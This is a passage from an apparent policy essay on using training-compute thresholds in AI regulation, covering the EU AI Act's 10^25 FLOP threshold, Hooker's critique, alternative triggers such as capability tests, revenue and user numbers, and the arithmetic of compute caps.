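Thresholds also need a way to stay current. Erben and colleagues describe a dynamic threshold, set for example at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. No committee would have to update it, but someone would have to know the size of the largest run, which the leading developers no longer publish. It also makes planning harder, because a developer starting a run at exactly a tenth of the record could fall out of scope before finishing if a rival set a new record. A company could also announce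 an enormous run partly to raise the threshold for everyone, including itself.

Regular reviews are more predictable, but companies can time their training runs around them. Because of this, and because the field moves quickly, the study's main text favors continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, while its summary recommends twice-yearly reviews. Regulators could combine the two by keeping permanent staff on the question, publishing the range in which they expect the next thresholds to fall, and changing the legal number only at set dates except in an emergency. Training runs last two to six months, so a developer would usually know the rules before starting one.

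Compute may not grow as fast as a published schedule assumes. Suppose a threshold starts at a tenth of the largest run and rises 4.5-fold a year, but the largest runs grow only threefold. After three years the threshold is at a third of the largest run, and before the end of the sixth year it exceeds the largest run and covers no one. This is plausible, since GPT-5 apparently took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Erben and colleagues identify a worse version of this problem, in which developers keep reusing an existing base model and improve it with post-training that uses little compute. Total compute then hardly changes while capability does, and no compute threshold, rising or falling, would pick out the best models. They saw no sign of this in 2025, though GPT-5 looks like a partial example.

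### What the Commission has done

The Commission can change the compute threshold without a new law, by adopting a delegated act. Article 51 requires it to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. That wording favours a threshold that follows the frontier. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to block a delegated act, or six if they ask for more time. At current growth, the largest training runs get about 50% bigger in three months.

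France and Germany were already pushing for a higher threshold in July 2025 to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision and a way for companies to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief governments that September and preferred to handle the matter separately from its wider simplification of digital rules.

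By February 2026 a review of the compute threshold was on the Commission's list of priorities for the year. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes the list, based on an internal note seen by the news service MLex. According to the note, the Commission also moved work on the criteria for systemic risk down the list. That order is strange, because the Commission would use those criteria to designate dangerous models below the threshold, and it will need to do so more often if the threshold rises.

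In April the Commission still hadn't committed itself. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months. In July the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the AI Act to simplify how companies and authorities apply it. It postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems, but the National Law Review reports that the rules for general-purpose models, including the systemic-risk duties, kept their original timetable.

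Enforcement therefore started under the old threshold. On 24 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for these rules, sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. No new threshold appears to have followed by late November. By then the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It was clear without a FLOP count that these two companies deserved attention.

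For now, verifying how much compute developers use may matter more than the exact threshold, because even a carefully updated threshold does little good if a developer can report half of what it used without anyone being able to tell. Uuk also reports on an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers point out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including claims about compute.

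### Hooker's critique

Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) is the best-known case against compute thresholds. Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, that governments chose their thresholds without showing why those amounts of compute are dangerous, and that many improvements come from outside the main training run. Hooker also points out that newer small models often beat older large ones. Llama 3 8B, for instance, outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 22 times as many parameters.

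The gap between the two models is somewhat smaller in compute than in parameters. Training Falcon, with 180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion tokens, took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta trained the small Llama on 15 trillion tokens, using 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or about a fifth as much. That is still a large difference, yet the small Llama outperformed Falcon within a year. This fits what Mertens and colleagues later found about models with similar amounts of compute.

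Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises relevant problems but misjudges the purpose of thresholds and misdescribes some of the rules that use them. They treat a threshold as a filter, which doesn't have to measure risk accurately, and they see no better filter available before training. They also expect the relationship between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust.

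This reply works for the rules in the table, which mostly require notices, tests and published plans, but it doesn't address Hooker's complaint about the numbers themselves. Neither the EU nor the US explained why it set its threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 rather than three times higher or lower, and a regulator could defend almost any figure by saying "it is only a filter". The expectation of gradual change also looks weaker than it did in 2024. Within about a year, reasoning models let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute, by Epoch AI's rough estimate. The EU spent longer than that discussing whether to move its threshold.

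Hooker suggests replacing fixed thresholds with a percentile, so that a rule covers the top few percent of models released in a year, and combining compute with other signs of risk in a single index. A percentile has the same problem with secrecy as any relative threshold. It also depends on how many unimportant models people release. If a rule covers the top 1% and hobbyists release enough extra models to double the total from 1,000 to 2,000, the regulator has to examine 20 models instead of 10, though nothing has changed at the frontier.

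California's experience suggests that the objection to compute thresholds carries more weight when the duties are heavy. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. He said that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed the current law, which uses the same 10^26 threshold. The vetoed bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and forbidden them to release a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, while the law he signed mainly requires disclosure. His concern about a false sense of security applies equally to both, although other things, including the politics, had also changed.

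### Other triggers

The three other triggers that come up most often are a model's capabilities, its developer's size and its number of users. They differ widely in what anyone knows about them when a decision is due.

| Trigger | Before training | After training, before release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Planned amount, usually close to the final one | Final amount | Final amount |
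| Capability tests | Forecasts from earlier or smaller models | Test results | Results with better tools and more inference |
| Company revenue or spending | Last year's accounts | Last year's accounts | Last year's accounts |
| Number of users | A guess based on earlier products | The same guess | Actual number |

Capability tests come closest to measuring what regulators care about, but they happen too late to decide whether a developer should give notice of a training run. Even after training, a regulator can't test every model, so it needs some way to choose which ones to test. A government could keep its tests secret to stop companies preparing for them, but then a developer couldn't work out in advance whether the rule would apply to it.

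Effective compute falls between raw FLOP and capability tests, but outsiders can't check it.

A trigger based on the company avoids many of the arguments about how to count compute. If the duties fall on the developer, an official doesn't have to decide whether synthetic data, discarded experiments or a later round of reinforcement learning belong to a particular model. The rule can also cover models that the company uses only internally, and the compute it uses to answer users. But a trigger based on revenue could catch a supermarket chain, because revenue has no particular connection with danger. Spending on AI research would be more relevant, but an official would need to look inside the accounts to find it, and companies could argue about what counts as research. Combining revenue with compute, as California does, excludes the supermarket but still misses a new company that has investors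 and no sales.

The number of users measures a model's reach, which compute doesn't. A modest model that runs on half a billion phones can do a lot of harm by being wrong, even if it couldn't help anybody attack a power grid. The AI Act's criteria for designating a model include reach, and the Act presumes a high impact on the market if the developer has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Heim and Koessler suggest pairing compute with the number of users to catch the most widely used models, and with capability tests to catch the most capable ones.

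Both pairings start with compute because it is available first. A regulator could look at planned compute and company size before training, add test results before release and consider users after release, dropping models that look harmless at each stage. The main weakness is that a small model from an unknown company never enters the process unless somebody reports it. The AI Act relies on its scientific panel to notice such models.

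### Caps on training compute

A cap forbids anyone to train a model above a certain amount of compute. This asks much more of the number than a filter does. Let C be a model's training compute and T the threshold. A filter is useful if

P(dangerous | C > T) > P(dangerous | C ≤ T)

which says only that danger is more common above the line than below it. The difference has to be big enough to justify the cost of looking, but that isn't a high bar. For a cap to keep people safe, it needs

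P(dangerous | C ≤ T) ≈ 0

because nobody will examine the models below the line. It also has to forbid so few harmless models that people are willing to live with it.

The invented example from earlier easily meets the first condition, because dangerous models are much more common above the line (18 in 50) than below it (2 in 250). The same threshold would fail as a cap. It would forbid 32 harmless models and leave two dangerous ones legal. If either of those two could cause a catastrophe, the cap would have achieved very little.

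People who favour caps disagree widely about where to put them. The plan by Scher and others that Barnett examines would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, proposed 10^27 in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), along with a limit on how fast a system may run. The lower cap would have stopped Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose parameters anyone has been able to download since 2024, apparently without disaster, while the higher one would allow almost every model trained so far. A thousandfold disagreement between people with broadly similar fears shows how little anyone knows about how much compute makes catastrophe possible.

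Supporters can answer that ignorance is the reason for a cap. If tests can miss dangers, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* argues, and a mistake could be irreversible, it makes sense to set the cap well below the level where danger is likely and accept the loss of many harmless models. On this view T doesn't have to be accurate as long as it is low enough.

That works for a while. If the least compute that could produce a catastrophic model is D today and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the cap stops being safe after

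t = ln(D/T) / ln(g)

years. With D at 10^26 and T at 10^24, this gives 4.2 years if g is 3 and 2.6 years if it is 6. If D is really 10^25, the safe period is half as long. To remain effective, the cap has to keep falling, so it doesn't share the filter's dilemma about whether to go up or down. It has the harder task of persuading governments to forbid, every year or two, models that were legal before. And it says nothing about what people do with models that already exist, unless it comes with limits on inference and further training.

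A cap also depends much more on enforcement than a filter does. Developers have only a moderate reason to evade a filter, because it requires only some tests and paperwork. But whoever breaks a cap may end up with the most capable model in the world, while everyone else has agreed not to build one. Rival governments would have to verify each other's compliance, mostly with methods that rely on companies cooperating.

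Finally, governments would need a way to decide when to raise or lift a cap. They would want evidence that a larger model was safe, but nobody can test a model that the cap forbids training. They could allow one larger run under supervision and examine the result, but they would be relying on the same capability tests whose blind spots were the main argument for the cap.
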